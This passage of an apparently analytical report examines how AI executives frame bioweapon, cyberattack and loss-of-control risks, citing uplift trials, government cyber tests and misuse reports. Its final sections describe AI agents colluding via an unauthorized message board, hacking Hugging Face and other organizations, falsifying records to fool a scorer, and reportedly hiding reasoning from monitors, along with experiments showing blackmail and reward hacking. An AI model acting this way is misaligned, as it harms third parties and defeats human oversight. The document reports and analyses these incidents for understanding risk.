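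The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues used models from the first half of 2025, so their results don't show how well the safeguards of late 2026 work.

Anthropic has run trials closer to the scenario it fears. In 2025 it gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. Those written by people using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher and had fewer critical failures than those written by people with only the internet.

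In 2026 Anthropic asked five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, to develop catastrophic scenarios with an early version of Mythos 5. The teams said the model helped a lot, but graders found at least one critical gap in every plan.

A more worrying result came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists outscored all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, and nobody tested the plans, but the exercise suggests that AI can sometimes substitute for rare expertise.

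### From answers to laboratory work

Sceptics object that answering questions about biology is very different from succeeding in a laboratory. Much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is hard to put into words. The best test of this objection is the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

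In a study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work without instruction on five tasks. Together, the tasks modeled the process of making a virus, using a harmless one. Half the participants had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

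AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI users did get further through the intermediate steps, and more of them grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), although that difference was not quite statistically significant.

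So few people finished that the trial couldn't reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chance of success, but a very large effect is unlikely, at least for the models of that time.

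Experts and forecasters had predicted, on average, that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, far more than actually did. Anyone who judged the danger from test scores alone would probably have overestimated it too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, compares this trial with the one by Zhang and colleagues and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

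Anthropic had partly answered the sceptics before these results came out. Its 2024 pilot with eight people found no evidence that Claude helped with basic laboratory tasks. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which suggested that unwritten skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought. Such a small pilot of simple tasks can't show much, though the larger trial also found that novices grew cells better than its designers had expected.

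The stronger reply is that the trial tested complete beginners with models that are now more than a year old. AI may help someone with a biology degree more, because that person can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Anthropic's crop exercise also suggests this, but it took place on paper. The newest evidence doesn't settle the question either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by Reflection, the company that makes Beam, describes a small trial meant to test whether releasing the model would add to the risk. Novices wrote plans with either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result wasn't statistically significant.

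A large effect in the laboratory might not increase the danger by the same amount. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. The smaller increase makes sense if most of that likelihood comes from accidents and trained attackers, which help for novices wouldn't affect. These are judgments rather than measurements, but a doubling would still be serious.

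### Safeguards and actual misuse

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on filters that block a narrow range of answers about weapons and tightened security against theft of the model. It called these measures a precaution because it had no proof that the model was dangerous, but could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with a basic science education develop a weapon.

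By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as able to give such a person significant help with known weapons, though it said it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model couldn't yet replace the world-leading specialists needed for new kinds of weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra filters that route advanced biology questions to a less capable model. It also admitted that a determined, well-funded state might have a significant chance of getting the unprotected version, for example by stealing it.

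In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the actor couldn't get elsewhere. This claim is much firmer than the company's statement from the year before. It is based on Anthropic's own capability assessments, because nobody can ethically test whether a real attack would work.

There is little evidence of actual misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers eight months of attempts to misuse Claude. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* counts five biological cases among them, in which researchers sought help with work that could have aided weapons development. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists evaded regional restrictions and disguised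 the purpose of their research, but Anthropic was unsure of their aims, which may have been legitimate. Even if they weren't, these were trained scientists, whereas most of the trials have focused on novices.

### Convenience or evidence

Bioweapons are also an easy danger for executives to talk about. Since Covid-19, most people can easily imagine a pandemic. The culprit in these scenarios is a terrorist or a hostile state rather than the company's product. Screening DNA orders is a limited remedy that doesn't restrict AI development, and it has support from both Republicans and Democrats.

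Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial." Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) quotes another signatory, Ben Brooks, who wrote that the letter brought together "some unusual bedfellows" on an important and tractable issue. People who doubt that AI adds much to the danger can sign it too, because screening would be useful anyway.

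The timing suggests that evidence only partly explains the prominence of bioweapons. Amodei was already warning senators about biological attacks in July 2023. An experiment that year found no significant difference between attack plans people wrote with language models and those written with the internet alone, as Anthropic later acknowledged. He was making a forecast, though, and models have learned a great deal of biology since then. The trial of 153 novices gives much less support to his prediction that models would help people carry out attacks.

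Altman dropped bioweapons from his main list of dangers between January and September 2026, even though test results had become more worrying in that time. Evidence of actual harm doesn't explain why pathogens come first in private, since Anthropic's September report describes cyberattacks with real victims but only suspected biological cases.

The potential severity of an attack better explains the private answers. A pathogen is one of the few ways a small group might kill millions of people, so even a modest chance that AI would help is enough to put it at the top of a list of fears. The tests and trials have made that chance harder to dismiss, but they haven't shown that an attack is likely.

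Convenience doesn't easily explain Anthropic's safeguards either. Its filters send biologists to a weaker model, which makes the product worse for paying customers, and Anthropic has said it needs to make the filters more precise. The AI companies gave up almost nothing by comparison when they signed the letter.

Convenience helps explain why the leaders jointly requested DNA screening, which would place duties on others rather than on their own companies. Amodei and Hassabis, who signed the request with Altman, Suleyman and Wang, were willing to accept duties for their own companies too, since both called for safety tests of AI models that summer.

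## Cyberattacks by people using AI

AI leaders have feared cyberattacks less than bioweapons, but evidence of harm from cyberattacks came sooner. Amodei gave hacking only one paragraph of its own in his long January 2026 essay, but by June he was describing cyber risk as already present. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

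### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers went after about 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful.

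Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention. In an earlier case it identified in June 2025, people still directed the operation closely.

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic thought this was still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The figures come from Anthropic, which could see only what the hackers did with Claude, so its estimate may miss work they did elsewhere.

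Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse like this. It answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defense, and that its investigators had used Claude to analyze data from the attack. This is a good reason to give Claude to defenders but a weaker one to sell it widely, because the hackers also had accounts.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

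Amodei wrote his January essay after this campaign, so the campaign alone didn't move hacking up his list. The bigger change came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

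Anthropic released the model only to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

The announcement was both a warning and a product launch. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread to less careful actors, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe." It also called the same abilities "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws," and listed the price participants would pay once the credits ran out. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) described the model to Amazon's cloud customers as "a fundamentally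 new model class."

The two messages are compatible, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to repair. But this means that a warning about hacking is also a claim about the product's quality. Warnings about bioweapons help sales much less, since few customers would pay more for a model because it could help someone make a virus.

OpenAI sent a similar double message in September, saying that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares. They had to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe enough.

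### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Outside tests are useful because a company with a product to sell has a reason to exaggerate. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that often tests models before their release, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get into them without human help.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute couldn't conclude the same about well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no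 penalty for setting off alarms.

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was notably better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the disagreement arose partly because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in further tests in May, Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

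Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, after failing at it in April. This result is the most relevant to catastrophic risk because such systems run power stations and water plants, where a break-in can cause physical harm as well as expose data.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

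On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. The network had stronger security than the earlier one and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK's hardest cybersecurity test in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government hadn't expected a model to solve the test until 2027 (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*).

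Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result applies to someone who has stolen the models or bypassed their safeguards, rather than to an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber. The institute still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling," because the models had done original security research of a kind it hadn't seen before.

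The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "critical" rating of both models, so the executives weren't exaggerating here about what their products could do. But a simulation can't show how many people are using AI to attack real networks, or how much damage those attacks do.

### Attacks outside the tests

For most of 2026, attacks had not yet matched the warnings. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

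By November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Geo News reported that recent targets of AI-assisted attacks included the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The companies' August warning that organizations had only months now looks reasonable.

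But the attacks were less advanced than the warnings had suggested. The NCSC found that attackers were relying on cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models, and that they exploited only known weaknesses. Anthropic had warned in April about a model that finds previously unknown flaws. Ordinary attacks came first, in larger numbers and faster and cheaper than before, against organizations that had neglected basic security.

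Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report included blocked attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). But a company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, so no company's report will include a hacker running an open model on a private computer.

### Whether restricted access helps defenders

The argument for giving defenders early access is that if other developers will soon have equally capable models, defenders should use the time before then to repair the most important software. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted this argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The May tests support it, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's original score within weeks.

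There are also signs that flaws are being fixed on a large scale. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that developers of Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, though Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) doesn't attribute these repairs to Anthropic's project.

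However, calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for it. The day after the announcement, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough from an AI company." The choice of partners also favored large businesses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use the model before many of their competitors. None of the eleven launch partners was a hospital or a water treatment plant, though the August letter named both as likely targets.

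Anthropic's best reply is that hospitals run software from companies like these, so one fix by Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect thousands of hospitals. On this view, the most widely used suppliers are the right place to start, even if they are also good customers. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to qualified security professionals through three levels of access. This partly addresses the complaint about favoritism, though it took six months.

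The warnings have also hurt the companies. Axios reported that fears about hacking led the US government to restrict or delay access to frontier models twice in the summer of 2026, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. A company interested only in publicity would have to weigh the risk of such restrictions. The advertising was also largely accurate, since the UK institute's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models.

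The harder problem is that a repair protects only those who install it. The attackers of autumn 2026 exploited known weaknesses, so finding new ones sooner would have done little for their victims. David Chismon of the NCSC has argued that AI favors attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, for example, whereas a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the systems that keep patients alive. Early access is still worthwhile for the companies that write the software, but its value is better measured by how many of their users install the repairs in time than by how many flaws the companies find.

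### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The question of what to tell the public became sharper with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted, thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to acquire this skill. The world was already replacing its encryption with post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand future quantum computers, and could still change which algorithms it adopted.

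The next disclosures caused alarm. On November 30 Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers said wasn't practical. Two days later the US National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the call. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged. Its title comes from a US official's attempt to calm people down.

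On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings weren't "an immediate threat to the public" and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards. They didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

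The reassurance covers only these findings and only the present. The attack that Anthropic had announced on November 30 did concern post-quantum standards, though only in theory. Both companies also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they don't expect the reassurance to hold for long.

Secrecy has also fed rumors. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that the rumors had become increasingly dire because nobody had explained whether the flaws merely weaken the affected algorithms or break them completely. Publishing the details would have ended the rumors, but it could have helped attackers. Outsiders therefore have to take the companies' word for how serious the flaws are, at least until the replacement is further along.

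The companies also used the statement to argue against limits on their research. They wrote that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing it, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic had defended Project Glasswing similarly. The argument is strong when defenders can act on a discovery before others repeat it, as they can here by changing their encryption. It is weaker as a case for building ever more capable models, because each new model can also find flaws that defenders haven't had time to repair.

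### Who the attacker is and how urgent the danger is

Axios compared the 2026 policy proposals of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis and found that all three cited dangerous hacking abilities as an imminent threat to national security. They differ more on who the attacker would be. Altman's example in July 2025 was an adversary of the United States, but by October 2026 he was also talking about ordinary hacks.

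Amodei's company has documented a state-sponsored attacker, but the safeguards he proposed in June 2026 would apply no matter who the attacker is. Outside experts would test every frontier model for cyber risk, and the government could block a dangerous one. Hassabis thinks attackers could range from individuals to rogue nations, and in December 2025 he already considered the danger close to present.

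Zuckerberg thinks the danger comes from an attacker who has a hacking system that others lack, so he would give everyone one. Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Zuckerberg's plan works only if defenders can use AI about as well as attackers can, and Chismon doubts that they can.

Musk is harder to classify because his September 2026 warning was about AI in general. He referred to his 2014 claim that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

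That same month, after AI agents had broken into systems during tests over the summer, Amodei warned of a cyberattack with no human attacker. He said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, ABC News reported.

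## Loss of control over AI systems

In September 2026, Amodei warned about a loss of control in which a swarm of AI agents would have no criminal or hostile state behind it. Keeping AI away from bad actors wouldn't stop such a swarm. AI leaders have described loss of control in at least four ways, each of which implies that different people are responsible for preventing it.

### Four ways to describe the danger

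| Description | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid | Nobody yet |
| An engineering problem | In 2025 Hassabis wanted guardrails that AI systems couldn't move | The developers |
| Gradual dependence | In 2025 Altman imagined a US president following advice from an AI system without understanding it | Anyone who hands decisions to AI |
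| A present emergency | In September 2026 Amodei said a swarm might take over the internet within six months to a year | All the leading companies, and governments |

AI executives sometimes refer to science fiction while still taking the danger seriously. Altman compared the danger to a film but still called it grave. Amodei has complained about science-fiction language, yet he titled the section on autonomy risks in his January 2026 essay "I'm sorry, Dave," which is HAL 9000's reply when it refuses an astronaut's order. He thinks the many stories in models' training data about AI rebelling against people could affect how a model expects itself to behave.

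Describing loss of control as an engineering problem suits AI companies because it makes them the experts and leaves the solution to them. But perfect guardrails wouldn't help the president in Altman's example, whose AI adviser has done nothing wrong. Voters, officials and company boards would have to decide which choices to keep for themselves, and AI companies can't do that for them by retraining a model.

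One company can't deal with the emergency alone, because the swarm could come from any laboratory that carried on as before. Amodei's September essay therefore proposed a plan for governments and the whole industry.

### Amodei's argument for autonomy risk

Of these leaders, Amodei made the most detailed argument about loss of control, in his January essay. He thought his "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the question was whether it would.

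He rejected two answers. One is that it can't happen, because developers train models to do what people ask. Nobody worries that a robot vacuum cleaner will turn to murder, since nothing in it could produce the impulse. The other is that it must happen, because power helps with almost every task a model practises in training, so the model will learn to seek power everywhere. Amodei's own argument has four premises:

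- Training produces models whose behavior developers can't reliably predict.
- Some of these models will acquire harmful dispositions that persist.
- As models become more capable, such dispositions become dangerous to humanity.
- Developers may not notice or correct the problem in time.

He concluded that the danger is real but not inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles." Some critics think he overstates the danger and others think he understates it, and the two groups dispute different parts of his argument.

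Amodei wrote that AI models are unpredictable and that making one is more like growing something than building it. His evidence includes flattery, laziness, deception and blackmail by models. Critics who think he overstates the danger say the worst examples come from staged experiments. In one, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, and Claude deceived the company's employees and worked against them. In another, Anthropic told Claude it would be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown.

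Amodei replied that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers might recognize only afterwards. His best example comes from environments that Anthropic actually used for training. The company told Claude not to cheat but made it possible to do so. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person," and then behaved destructively in other ways.

Pessimists such as Yudkowsky make the opposite complaint, that Amodei treats unpredictability as a reason for doubt when it should make people more afraid. Yudkowsky argues that power helps with almost any goal. If so, developers could predict that a model will seek power even if they can't predict its goals.

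Amodei gives deliberately strange examples of harmful dispositions. A model might decide to exterminate people because they eat animals, believe that it is in a video game and wins by defeating everyone else, or simply develop a paranoid or violent personality. He wrote that people can see that something of this kind could happen without knowing which of these will.

Sceptics find such warnings too vague. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype about existential risk is "disproportionate to its likelihood." Das was talking about warnings in general, but the complaint applies to Amodei's list, which has no probabilities or dates that could prove it wrong. Pessimists object that the list makes disaster look like a freak event, when a sane model with an ordinary task might also harm people who were in its way.

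Objections to the premise about capability are more practical. Amodei thinks the best one is that AI has no body. He answered that it could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a lot of work for someone they have never met.

Zuckerberg raised another objection that August, arguing that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Amodei had already argued in January that companies train their models in similar ways, so the models could all fail in the same way at the same time. He added that even a few bad ones might do great harm with weapons that are hard to defend against. Mowshowitz raises the opposite concern, that if a "country of geniuses" would quickly design better AI, there would be less time to fix anything.

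Amodei was most hopeful about correction. Optimists can point to how Anthropic dealt with the model that thought it was bad. The company told Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help Anthropic understand its training environments. Cheating then no longer implied anything about Claude's character, and the destructive behavior stopped.

That fix worked because Anthropic had found the problem. Amodei remained optimistic, but he admitted that tests before release may miss other problems, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes detect that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real use, it behaved worse.

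Some of his own staff are less confident. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." The case for optimism depends on this premise more than on the other three, and the incidents of summer 2026 gave reasons to doubt it.

### OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

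On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI called this a "security incident" in the title of its statement, and Altman called it a "significant security incident," according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the hacking was serious, calling it unprecedented. But it also described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test and said they went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal," which a reader could have taken as a description of excessive diligence.

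Five weeks later, OpenAI used much graver language. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it described a "warning shot" for the company and the world, in which AI agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed." It wrote that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control."

In the later account, OpenAI also admitted that one of its teams had seen agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of trouble, but not in these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It paused some training and kept its largest planned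 run on hold.

OpenAI reported that in later tests, its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when it added the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This is reassuring for customers, but it doesn't help with models that a company runs internally without those protections.

### What independent investigators found

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 already using the message board when the attack began, more than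 90% quickly took part.

The agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their "peers."

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had written that the models were after the test's answers, but many already had the answer they needed. They were guarding against a scoring program that might check how they got it. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the attack served no purpose.

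OpenAI's phrase "narrow testing goal" described the agents' goal accurately but was misleading about their behavior. Hundreds of agents with different tasks divided up the work, and some ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn something. About 7% of the agents whose records investigators examined had falsified part of those records.

In every case the investigators saw in which agents discussed falsifying records, the purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The findings don't support ABC News's report that the agents had sought to deceive human monitors.

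OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out most of the warning signs since May and a later breach of its own systems. The investigators couldn't question the model mainly responsible, and they relied on AI to read most of the records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and taking full credit for the investigation anyway.

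Even so, "warning shot" describes the findings much better than "security incident." In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators also used OpenAI's phrase, "warning shot," and added that this warning might be the last.

The break-in also provides some evidence both for and against Amodei's argument. Some agents stopped their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This resembles what pessimists predict, because the agents sought power as a means to an ordinary end, without delusions or hatred of people. But other agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Such differences between copies of the same models fit Amodei's view that models have mixed motives and don't all pursue power single-mindedly.

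### How Anthropic, Meta and Google described their incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," where a harness is the software and settings around a model.

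Anthropic had a reasonable case. It had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left the connection open. Claude mistook real organizations for part of the exercise and, unlike OpenAI's models, didn't break out of anything.

This explains how each incident began better than how it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of a test, and each time it carried on after eventually recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. Only the newest model, which Anthropic hadn't released, stopped after concluding that its target was real.

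If a locksmith is hired to break into an empty show house but his employer gives him the wrong address, he has made an honest mistake. If he sees family photographs on the wall and keeps drilling, the wrong address no longer explains his actions. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5's behavior was "short of ideal." It took "cautious optimism" from the newest model's restraint, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

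Anthropic found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. In January, Amodei had set the goal of training Claude in 2026 so that it "almost never" went against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values that Anthropic trains it to follow. Six runs may well count as almost never, but a very low failure rate is less comforting when there are millions of copies. At that rate, more than 2,000 of the 50 million inhabitants of Amodei's imaginary country would attack someone they shouldn't. The comparison is rough, because the test runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards.

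Meta said much less. On August 5 it disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another organization's service, and it blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular," according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta said the incident was similar to what other companies had reported. Irregular said the problem was the same one Anthropic had disclosed and that the model hadn't escaped from its test environment.

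WUWM (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give more details of what the model did. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether it behaved more like Opus 4.7 or like the model that stopped. On the day of the disclosure, Zuckerberg announced a preview of Muse Code, an AI agent for programmers. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that the disclosure raised "fundamental questions" about how the company contained and monitored its models.

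Google waited longest to disclose its incidents. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May, and Google learned of this at the end of July but decided it didn't have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The incidents became public in September. By then, Google was one of the few AI laboratories that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). The delay matters because disclosure had already proved useful. Anthropic might not have found its own incidents if OpenAI had also decided not to tell the public.

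### What employees say

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, accused many executives and senior researchers of playing down the danger. He wrote that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger, Anthropic's head of Alignment Science, replied that Coxon was correct. Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

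By November, people were also worried about particular models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

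According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If they are right, this is worse than what the investigators found in July, when agents were trying to fool a scoring program. It would also undermine one of OpenAI's main remedies after the Hugging Face break-in, which was to read more of its models' written reasoning. That works only if the reasoning is honest.

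Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. That seems to conflict with Marks's remark, although Marks may have meant senior researchers. If executives are out of touch, they may sincerely believe what they say in public, rather than playing down a danger they privately fear.

The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of employees agree with them. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a journalist. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute that the models were hard to control. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

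Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The summer's Hugging Face break-in supports this, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Withholding a model keeps malicious customers from using it, but does much less to prevent loss of control.

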